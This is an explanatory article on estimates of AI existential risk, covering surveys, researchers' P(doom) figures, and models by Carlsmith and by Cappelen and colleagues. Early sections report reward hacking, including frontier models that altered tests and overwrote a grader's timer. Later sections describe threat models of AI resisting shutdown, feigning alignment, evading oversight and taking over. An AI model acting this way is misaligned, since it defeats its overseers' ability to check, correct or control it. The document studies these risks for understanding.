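# How likely AI alignment is to succeed, and how much existential risk it is reasonable to accept

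## What is being estimated and what is being decided

AI alignment is research on making the goals and behavior of artificial intelligence (AI) systems match what humans value or intend. Many people in the field worry most about future systems more capable than any human. If such a system pursued goals that conflict with human interests, people might be unable to correct it, and humanity could die out or permanently lose control of its future. Researchers' estimates of that risk range from under 1% to over 95%. Companies and governments also have to decide whether to build such systems. An estimate alone can't settle that decision, because people who agree on the risk can still disagree about how much risk the benefits would justify.

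### Alignment and how it fails

In the simple video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an AI agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right end, then tested it with the coin placed randomly within its reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the right end, but it generally ignored the coin. Reaching the end and getting the coin had earned the same reward during training, so training did not distinguish between the two goals, and the agent learned the wrong one. More varied training levels made this error rarer.

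Sometimes the reward itself is wrong. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, in which players score by hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, but as DeepMind (2020) explains, the best policy under that reward was to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly.

Both games are old, but much more capable systems have shown similar behaviour. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes leading models that raised their scores on programming tasks by altering the tests or the scoring code. METR counted 6 such runs out of 24 on a task that asked for a faster piece of code, where one method was to overwrite the grader's timer.

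None of this endangered anybody, and the argument for a larger danger needs a further step. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith argues that because power is useful for a great many goals, many kinds of advanced AI agents might have incentives to resist shutdown, misrepresent their motives or acquire resources without permission. He says that an AI has "gone rogue" when it does such things and neither its user nor its designer intended them. He calls the extreme case loss of control, in which rogue AIs hold most of the power in the world and people have either died or lost any real influence over events. The AIs wouldn't need to conspire for this to happen, because many systems with different goals could go rogue separately and hold all the power between them while still fighting and trading with one another.

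### Existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Existential risk is the probability of such an event. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives two reasons not to define existential catastrophe simply as extinction. The first is that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can count. The second, more important reason is that some futures in which many people are alive look about as bad. For example, a totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to control the whole world permanently, with most future people living in misery.

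Greaves favours defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. The fraction is deliberately vague; Greaves suggests 90% but would also accept 50%. This definition uses extinction as the benchmark, so it assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad, which some ethical views deny. An advantage is that it covers cases where recovery is possible but unlikely, such as a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. A definition that required good futures to be impossible would exclude this case, even though humanity would probably have lost nearly all the value of its future.

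Whether permanent loss of control to AI is an existential catastrophe therefore depends on what happens afterwards. Greaves allows that the replacement of humans by other intelligent, sentient beings need not be a catastrophe from an impartial standpoint. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026), which examines how humanity could survive advanced AI, defines survival by what happens to humans. It counts three outcomes as failures to survive: extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so deep that humans can no longer make meaningful choices. It does not count a world where AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Carlsmith would count that world as a failure if the AIs had seized power, but not if humans had handed it over voluntarily.

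### What 10% means for something that happens once

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Someone with a 10% credence in an AI catastrophe thinks it about as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. The 10% can't be a frequency, since there is only one Earth to observe. A single outcome can't show whether the number was right, because both catastrophe and survival are compatible with 10%. But we can check a forecaster's record over many questions, where roughly one in ten of the events they gave a 10% chance should have happened.

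Greaves distinguishes credence from two other things people often mean by "the" probability. Evidential probability is the degree to which the available evidence supports a claim, whether or not anyone has worked it out. A bad day might make someone gloomier about humanity's future without changing the evidence. Objective chance is supposed to be a feature of the world. President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even", and Greaves suggests that a good theory of political behaviour might include a real chance of that sort. The figures people quote about AI are credences, which may or may not track the evidence well.

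P(doom) is the informal name for a credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. It has no standard definition. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, for example, gives 2.6% for misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, and separately about 8% for extinction or permanent disempowerment through other uses of AI. The period matters as much as the outcome. A constant risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 1% over a decade and about 63% over a thousand years, and Cappelen and colleagues have in mind a period of a few thousand years.

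### Four events that "solving alignment" can refer to

Someone who says that alignment will probably be solved might mean that a workable method exists and people will eventually find it. They might instead mean that people will find it before anyone builds AI powerful enough to threaten humanity, that the developers who matter will use it, or simply that things will turn out well. These are four different events, and the later ones can be much less likely than the earlier ones.

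To use invented numbers, if there is a 90% chance that an alignment method is eventually found, and a 60% chance that it arrives in time given that it is found, then the chance of having a method in time is 54%. If the relevant developers then adopt it with probability 80%, the chance falls to 43%. If a world that has adopted it goes well with probability 90%, the chance of a good outcome by this route is 39%. Someone with these estimates could truthfully answer "90%" or "39%" when asked about the prospects of alignment, depending on whether they meant finding a method or reaching a good outcome through it.

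Under Carlsmith's definition, someone can solve the alignment problem and the later steps can still fail. They have solved it once they have built superintelligent agents (agents vastly better than humans at almost any cognitive task) and can safely draw on the main benefits, with no loss of control so far. By then a rogue AI might already be loose. The careful developer might have too little power relative to reckless ones, or the safe method might take too much extra time and money to keep up in a race. The definition also doesn't restrict how people use the benefits, so a totalitarian regime could meet it while using its obedient superintelligence mainly for bad ends.

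### Why P(alignment solved) and P(doom) need not sum to one

Subtracting the probability of alignment from 1 gives P(doom) only if alignment guarantees survival and its absence guarantees catastrophe, and there are reasons to doubt both assumptions.

AI could cause a catastrophe even if alignment succeeds. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) classify the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans. Their five routes are killing intended by a state, by an institution, by an individual or by an AI, and killing that no one intends. An AI that faithfully does what its owner wants might prevent killing intended by the AI itself, but it could make a war or a terrorist attack more effective. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) adds a slower possibility that doesn't require any single AI to attempt a takeover, in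 which AI-driven harms gradually weaken economic and political structures until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

Humanity could also survive without alignment. Cappelen and colleagues describe how scientific barriers could stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful, a lasting ban could stop the research, or oversight could be good enough to detect and disable every dangerous system. They are pessimistic about oversight over long periods, since human monitors and shutdown switches sometimes fail and small risks add up. Still, any of the three can lower P(doom) even if no one solves alignment.

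Two invented cases show the effect. "Aligned" here means that a solution exists in time and developers use it.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "aligned" | 60% | 90% |
| Probability of catastrophe if aligned | 10% | 20% |
| Probability of catastrophe if not aligned | 50% | 50% |
| P(doom) | 6% + 20% = 26% | 18% + 5% = 23% |
| P(aligned) + P(doom) | 86% | 113% |

The sum is exactly 100% only when catastrophe despite alignment happens to be as likely as survival without it. The two cases differ by 30 percentage points on alignment but only 3 on doom, because Case B has a much higher risk of misuse or war.

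Cappelen and colleagues do a related calculation with four layers of protection: a technical barrier, a ban, alignment and oversight. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so P(doom) is the product of the chances that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. With a 50% chance of failure at each layer, the result is 6.25%. Someone who gives the layers success chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% in that order gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%. The calculation doesn't count catastrophe despite alignment separately, because it treats the alignment layer as holding only if the systems' goals prevent them from destroying humanity. A war that destroyed humanity with obedient AI would presumably count as a failure of that layer. Someone who defines alignment as doing what the operator intends would count the same war as a catastrophe despite alignment.

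### From a credence to a decision

To act on a credence, a person also needs a view of what they stand to gain and lose. Expected value combines the two. It is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a patient has 40 years left to live, and a drug would add 10 years if it works but kill immediately if it doesn't. With a 5% chance of death, the expected gain is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40, or 7.5 years. At 20%, the expected gain is zero. So 20% is this patient's risk cutoff, the highest probability of disaster at which going ahead is no worse than not going ahead. A patient with only 10 years left has a cutoff of 50%, because they have less to lose. If the loss were 9,990 years, perhaps because other people's lives also depended on the result, the cutoff would be 0.1%. The models used to derive cutoffs for AI are more elaborate, but their results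 also depend on a choice of which gains and losses to count.

The simplest rule is to go ahead if the credence is below the cutoff. Suppose Ana and Ben both put the risk from advanced AI at 10%. Ana's cutoff is 20% and Ben's is 2%, so Ana would build it and Ben would not. Clara puts the risk at 40%, but her cutoff is 50%, perhaps because she expects enormous benefits for people alive today, so she would build it too. David puts the risk at only 0.5%, but he won't accept more than 0.1%, so he would not build it. Knowing someone's P(doom) therefore isn't enough to tell whether they would build advanced AI.

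The credence also has to fit the decision. The 21.6% above accounts for the chance that nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI. Anyone deciding whether to build it needs the risk if it is built, which depends only on the last two layers and is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. Even this overstates the risk added by building it if humanity would face other dangers without AI. Cappelen and colleagues note that advanced AI might make destruction by other means less likely. If the total risk were 30% with AI and 5% without it, building it would add 25 percentage points.

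There are options between building advanced AI and never building it. Carlsmith thinks that giving up some of the benefits, or delaying them significantly, should be an option, though he doesn't try to say how much risk of losing control the benefits are worth.

The rule for comparing the credence with the cutoff is also open to dispute, especially when the credence is a range. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a hesitant pessimist who gives each of the four layers a 5% to 25% chance of success, which puts P(doom) between about 32% and 81%. (They print 24% for the lower end, but 0.75 to the fourth power is 0.316.) With a cutoff of 50%, this person would go ahead at the low end of the range and stop at the high end. Calculating expected value requires a single probability, and choosing the middle of the range is a decision about how to treat uncertainty. A more cautious rule might require the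 whole range to fall below the cutoff.

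## The estimates researchers have given

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest surveys on this question. Katja Grace, who leads them, writes in the group's *FAQ* that there have been four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Other groups have put similar questions to people with good forecasting records, and many well-known researchers have given their own estimates.

### The 2023 survey

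In October 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Grace and her colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Each participant received one of three questions about extinction. The first was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second was how likely human inability to control future advanced AI systems is to cause either outcome. The third was the same as the first, but limited to the next 100 years.

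The 1,321 people who answered the general question gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. For the version about losing control, the median was 10% and the mean 19.4%. For the version with the 100-year limit, the median was 5% and the mean 14.4%.

These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second probability can't be higher than the first, yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%, and the means differ by only about 3 percentage points. The time limit made less difference, as one would expect if most of the danger comes within a century. A commenter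 on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* thought it far-fetched that much of the risk would come later.

AI Impacts also asked participants to divide 100% probability among five outcomes of very capable AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues write that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on which question they answered. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

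### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business press, gives the main results. The median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 1,489 people answered, and their mean estimate was 18.2%. About 51% of them gave an estimate of at least 10%, and 26% gave one of at least 25%.

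The researchers disagree widely, which the median doesn't show. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, so a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or lower and a quarter put it at 25% or higher, with some at 100%.

Those quartiles also show how the most worried quarter of respondents pulls the mean far above the median. Even if everyone else gave the highest answer in their quarter (1%, 10% or 25%), they would add only about 9 of the mean's 18 percentage points. The most worried quarter must add at least the other 9, so their average answer must be around 36% or more. Neither the median, which is a typical respondent's answer, nor the mean represents a consensus. The mean is closer to what someone should believe if they trust every respondent equally, but a minority with high estimates largely determines it.

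The answers about timing show how much a survey like this depends on wording. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents gave a 50% chance of this by 2042. When it asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. People who give such different answers to two similar questions about dates may not have very stable views about extinction either.

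Respondents also disagreed about how fast AI should develop. Asked which pace over the following five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Half of the sample put the risk at 10% or more but only a third wanted to slow down, so at least some of the people who see a considerable risk must be willing to carry on regardless. However, the survey had no question about the highest risk respondents would accept.

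Extinction isn't most researchers' main worry. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. This result is compatible with the survey, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes.

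### Who answers

For the 2024 round of its survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six major venues in 2023. It got 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%, compared with about 15% in the previous round. It kept 1,580 of these after removing responses from people it had invited by mistake. If worried researchers are more likely to answer a survey on the future of AI, the results overstate how worried the field is.

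Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who now sits on OpenAI's board, suggested a way to estimate the size of this problem in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. He supposed that worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as the rest, which would lower the share giving a probability of 10% or more in 2023 from about 40% to about 20%. The same assumption would lower the 2024 survey's share from 51% to 26%. If the unworried were three times as likely to respond, perhaps because they saw no harm in the topic, the 2024 share would rise to 76%. A low response rate therefore leaves the share very uncertain, but about 760 people who publish at these venues still gave a probability of 10% or more.

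Portfolio reports that the survey team also thinks the sample underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. Those researchers know more about the newest systems but have a financial interest in them, so it isn't clear whether underrepresenting them raises or lowers the estimates. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, so they predate the incidents of 2026, including the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test.

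Critics have also objected that the 2023 survey leaned towards alarm, as Scientific American reported in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. But a self-selected sample can give much higher numbers than AI Impacts has ever found. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the general question to people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Beforehand, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, and the mean was 50.5%. The wording and date differed slightly from the 2023 survey, but the main difference was probably who attended.

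### Forecasters

People who know how to build AI systems aren't necessarily good at predicting their effects, so some studies have included people with a record of accurate forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with experts on particular risks and superforecasters (people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests). The median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

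Both groups also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, which the tournament defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The medians were 12% for the experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters. Each group thus thought a catastrophe several times more likely than extinction, and quoting one figure in place of the other creates an error larger than many of the disagreements between individual experts.

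In late spring 2026, the institute asked its standing panel of experts and superforecasters about an AI-caused disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Bloomberg, in an article that Insider.gr carried in Greek, called the institute's surveys the best attempt it knew of to answer whether AI will kill everyone. Bloomberg's own answer was "probably not", though it still found the odds worryingly high. The panel has also considered political harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts give a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two more of the eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040. That would be a grave harm but not an existential catastrophe.

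On some questions, the panel's experts predict one another's answers, so the results can be mistaken for probabilities of the events themselves. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* first reported a 23% probability of a "rapid progress" scenario. A correction explained that the average expert actually expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that this scenario had matched events best. An expert could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose the scenario while giving it no probability of coming true.

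Estimates from ordinary forecasting platforms fall between those of the tournament's two groups. The updated text of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, users of Metaculus, a site that collects and scores forecasts, gave human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 a mean probability of 5%. AI accounted for about 3 percentage points of this, more than any other risk.

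Experts give much higher probabilities for less extreme disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. They gave 18 of these more than a 10% chance of causing a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 if nothing much changes. But "catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and large wars and recessions have exceeded both, so these figures have almost no bearing on P(doom).

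### Individual researchers

The most quoted estimates come from individuals. The table lists some of them in order and keeps close to each person's own description of the event.

| Person | Event and condition | Period | Estimate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | Not stated | 99% | Cited in 2025 |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Human extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 3 years | 70% (reported) | September 2026 |
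| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Human extinction | Not stated | About 50% | 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% | September 2025 |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | A catastrophic outcome | Not stated | About 20% | July 2023 |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | AI ends humanity | Not stated | 10–20% | March 2024 |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Over 10% | September 2026 |
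| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Human extinction | Not stated | At least 10% | 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | AI kills all humans | 10 years | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | September 2026 |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | Existential catastrophe from AI | 100 years | About 10% | 2020 |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | Not stated | Under 0.01% | Cited in 2025 |

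Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are missing because their best-known claim is conditional. They say that if a laboratory builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone dies. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes this claim from the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who fully believes it might still have a P(doom) well below 100% if they thought governments were likely to stop anyone from building superhuman AI.

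The estimates at both ends of the table come from second-hand reports. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey, gives Yampolskiy's estimate as 99% and describes LeCun's as effectively zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts LeCun's below 0.01%, which makes Yampolskiy's about 10,000 times as high. The endnotes of *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cite a news report that Williams put the risk at 70% within three years.

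Williams's number is so high partly because it is conditional on there being no regulation or slowdown. Suppose, hypothetically, that someone puts the chance of extinction at 70% without regulation or a slowdown and 10% with either, and thinks the two scenarios are about equally likely. Their overall estimate would be about 40%. To compare Williams's number with Irving's 50%, a reader would need to know how likely Williams thinks regulation or a slowdown is.

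The estimates are just as hard to compare because they also cover different periods. Hinton's and Hubinger's 10% covers ten years, while Ord's covers a hundred. If the risk stayed at 10% a decade, the total risk by 2100 would be about 54%. Nobody in the table says it would stay there, and it may well not, because the danger could be concentrated in the years when systems first become able to overpower people. Almost all of a century's risk could then fall within a single decade. So the two figures could reflect the same view of AI or very different ones, depending on when each person expects such systems.

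Some of these statements are also much more tentative than they look in a table. Hinton told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate" the risk before agreeing that 10% was not unreasonable. Hubinger leads alignment research at Anthropic, but Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that he was giving a personal view and that he considers the risk from today's models low.

Some estimates have changed when other people repeated them. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says "this decade", which ends about six years earlier, and attributes the estimate to Anthropic researchers in general. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites Ord's total risk of one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100. Ord was estimating the risk of existential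 catastrophe, a broader category than extinction, over the next century.

### Who volunteers a number

The estimates in this table do not come from a random sample. Irving's and Nanda's come from interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, conducted by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. It says that those who agreed to talk were mainly people with something to say.

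The interviews still show that some well-informed people inside the companies building these systems hold such views, though not how many of their colleagues do. Nanda, who works at one of these companies, puts the risk at "at least 10%", which he calls absurdly high, and says he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced it.

PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI, also publishes a *List of p(doom) values*. According to its notes, the figure from Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, refers specifically to AI takeover, while an earlier estimate of Hinton's was for extinction within 30 years if AI stays unregulated. An average of such a list would have no clear meaning, because its entries refer to different events. People who consider the question absurd are also less likely to give a number, which probably pushes the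 average up.

The 2021 survey reported in *Existential risk from AI survey results*, which asked people working on long-term AI risk, produced higher estimates than three earlier anonymous surveys. A commenter on the results considered whether people give lower estimates publicly under their own names than in anonymous surveys, and found that the data did not support this. The choice of respondents seems to have affected the estimates more than anonymity did.

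### How one person's number changes with the event

In April 2023 Christiano published a breakdown of his views that avoids much of this confusion. He gave a 22% probability to an AI takeover, 20% to most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future in the same period.

The 46% is the sum of his estimates for three separate possibilities. He gave 22% to an AI takeover and 9% to most people dying without one, for example in a more destructive war. The other 15% was for ruining the future in some other way during a period of very fast change, such as by setting up a permanent dystopia. Takeover accounted for 11 points of his 20% for mass death, which is half of the 22%, so he thought most people would survive an AI takeover about half of the time.

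Christiano has given probabilities of 20%, 22% and 46% for different outcomes, any of which could be reported as his P(doom). Two researchers who quote 20% and 46% may therefore agree about AI and mean different things by "doom". Christiano also warned that his figures vary from day to day without any new evidence, so the second digit means very little.

Christiano's recent statements are more alarmed but include no numbers. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". By November 2026 he was saying, in a personal capacity, that there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the overthrow of the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly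 freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him alongside Ajeya Cotra of METR, who expects that AI systems emerging from a feedback loop of AI-driven research could easily overpower humanity.

The new alarm stems partly from a METR report of 5 November, which concluded that AI development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI itself. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Mother Jones calls the six-month scenario an outlier even within the AI safety community, where most people expect the extreme risks to be a few years away. Christiano's latest remarks are not an update of his 46% estimate. They concern a much shorter period and a disaster that kills many people, which need not ruin humanity's future. "Reasonable chance" is also too vague to compare with that estimate, since it could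 mean 5% or 40%.

### Estimates of alignment itself

Few people have published a probability that alignment will succeed. The control question in the AI Impacts surveys comes close, but it asks about failure and catastrophe together. Someone who answers 10% might think that loss of control is certain and has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, or that it has a 10% chance of happening and would certainly cause one.

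*Existential risk from AI survey results* reports more direct estimates, which 44 people working on long-term AI risk gave in 2021. They were asked for the chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was about 30% and the mean about 40%. This outcome requires both misalignment and terrible results, so each person's probability of misalignment should be at least as high as their answer. The median answer therefore implies at most about a 70% chance that alignment succeeds. The group was small, and many of its members had chosen their careers because they took the problem seriously.

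The essay *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* estimates the chance of alignment separately from the chance of survival. It gives a 70% chance that ordinary training methods avoid catastrophic misalignment and, if they don't, a 70% chance that researchers find a method that does. Alignment therefore has a 9% chance of failing (30% of 30%) and a 91% chance of succeeding. The essay multiplies the 9% by a 90% chance that anyone builds superintelligent agents, a 40% chance that people don't shut the AI down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that the AI could defeat humanity. The result is a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, so more than two thirds of the alignment failures in this estimate don't lead to that outcome.

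Hubinger has given a probability of extinction but not a probability that alignment will succeed. He wrote that researchers don't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and are not clearly on track to have one. That describes the current state of research, and it is compatible with a wide range of probabilities that they will find a method in time.

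## Why the estimates differ

Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% might disagree about how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it is to align, or how well people would respond once things started to go wrong. We can't tell which from the totals alone. Several researchers have split the catastrophe into steps and given a probability for each, so that others can see where they disagree.

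### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides one route to catastrophe into six claims about the world by 2070. The claims concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or business strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. Carlsmith gives each claim a probability, assuming all the earlier claims are true.

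| Claim, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
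| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for cases that skip a step, such as a less capable system that seeks power anyway. In May 2022 he raised the total to over 10%, but his note includes no new factors. Setting the first two claims to 100% would bring the 2021 product to about 10%, though that may not be why he raised his estimate. His 2021 numbers therefore already implied a risk of about 10% if such systems became feasible and people had strong reasons to build them. This conditional risk is closer to what someone deciding whether to build them needs to know.

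The third claim concerns alignment. Carlsmith expected full alignment to be very difficult, but he gave this claim only 40% because a system can be safe enough without being fully aligned. It only has to avoid seeking power in the situations it actually encounters, and developers can limit both those situations and the system's abilities. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before release, unless a system was pretending to be aligned. He thought such pretence was possible, but a fairly specific kind of behaviour.

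If alignment is that hard, Carlsmith expects the less responsible developers to deploy their systems anyway and others to feel pressure to follow. He still sees some hope at the fourth step, because smaller accidents would probably come first and might prompt a response, the systems might be too limited to do that much damage, and developers would have strong reasons to avoid causing it. The fifth step has a lower probability because a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less than humanity losing all its power.

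If someone accepts all of these numbers except the third, changing it to 10% lowers the total to 1.3%, and changing it to 90% raises it to 12%. So a different view of how hard alignment is can't by itself turn Carlsmith's estimate into Yampolskiy's 99%. A total of 95% requires an average of about 99% on each of the six claims, while an average of 46% gives a total of 1%. People with very high estimates either think every claim is almost certain or don't accept that catastrophe requires all six. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

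Some philosophers doubt the last claim. An AI that took over might create a good future if sufficiently intelligent systems tend to discover what is morally right and act on it. Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that this possibility lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, since nobody can be certain of it. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess, which wouldn't start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, as it became more intelligent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, commenting on a draft of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, writes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that he doesn't know whether an AI's goals are independent of its abilities in the sense that will matter in practice.

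### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues start from survival instead. Each of their four layers of protection is also a story about how humanity survives, and they think anyone who expects survival should say which story they believe. Stories of survival also sound speculative once they are spelled out, as stories of destruction do.

In the first story, a scientific barrier stops AI progress. Cappelen and colleagues counter that AI systems may become able to improve AI systems, so that each advance speeds up the next. Even without superintelligence, millions of human-level systems running much of the economy and many weapons could pose an existential risk. Sceptics reply that today's language models will never learn to plan just by getting bigger, or that developers will run out of human data to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues think these objections apply more to the next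 few decades than to the next few thousand years.

One obstacle to a worldwide ban is that each developer gains by continuing while everyone shares the risk. An accident might frighten governments into agreeing to a ban, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships and Three Mile Island held back American nuclear power. But cars remain legal even though accidents kill over a million people a year, and no accident has yet influenced a technology's development for as long as a thousand years.

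AI systems are aligned, in their sense, if they have no reason to destroy humanity, even if they aren't good. A system interested only in obscure mathematics might qualify. But companies want AI workers that promote the company's interests, often at other people's expense. Pursuing almost any goal also takes energy and hardware that people want. And if a laboratory built an AI that left for space and left everyone alone, its researchers would then try to build one they could use.

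That leaves oversight, where Cappelen and colleagues expect small risks to add up over time, and safety tools and dangerous abilities to improve at uneven rates. Even if safety is usually ahead, there would be periods when nobody can yet control a new ability, and enough such periods could be fatal.

In two example calculations by Cappelen and colleagues, an optimist who gives every layer a 90% chance of success gets a 0.01% chance of destruction, and a pessimist who gives every layer 10% gets 66%. The optimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times lower than the pessimist's, and the optimist's chance of survival is about three times higher. (The paper mistakenly applies the 6,561 figure to survival.) Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5%. If there is an 80% chance that a scientific barrier or a ban stops extremely powerful AI, alignment or oversight must succeed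 in at least 75% of the remaining cases to keep the total risk under 5%, and they consider that a strong assumption.

Optimists do believe it, though. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* gives alignment a 91% chance of success, which would lower the total in this example to 1.8% even before counting oversight. So the 5% minimum depends on the authors' arguments against alignment and oversight, and someone who finds those arguments weak has no reason to accept the minimum.

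The four layers may also leave out some of the danger. In a reply to the paper, Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, points out that a scientific barrier wouldn't prevent the slower catastrophe described earlier, because ordinary AI systems used throughout the economy, government and armed forces could gradually weaken all three. An early accident might not prompt a ban either, because a system can absorb shocks while it weakens. Before a financial crisis, for example, banks can keep operating as their cash reserves fall, so nothing visibly fails until the system is close to collapse. Vredenburgh would also count a future in which people survive with very low wellbeing as an existential catastrophe. Two people could therefore agree about all four layers and still give different estimates.

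### How splitting an event changes the estimate

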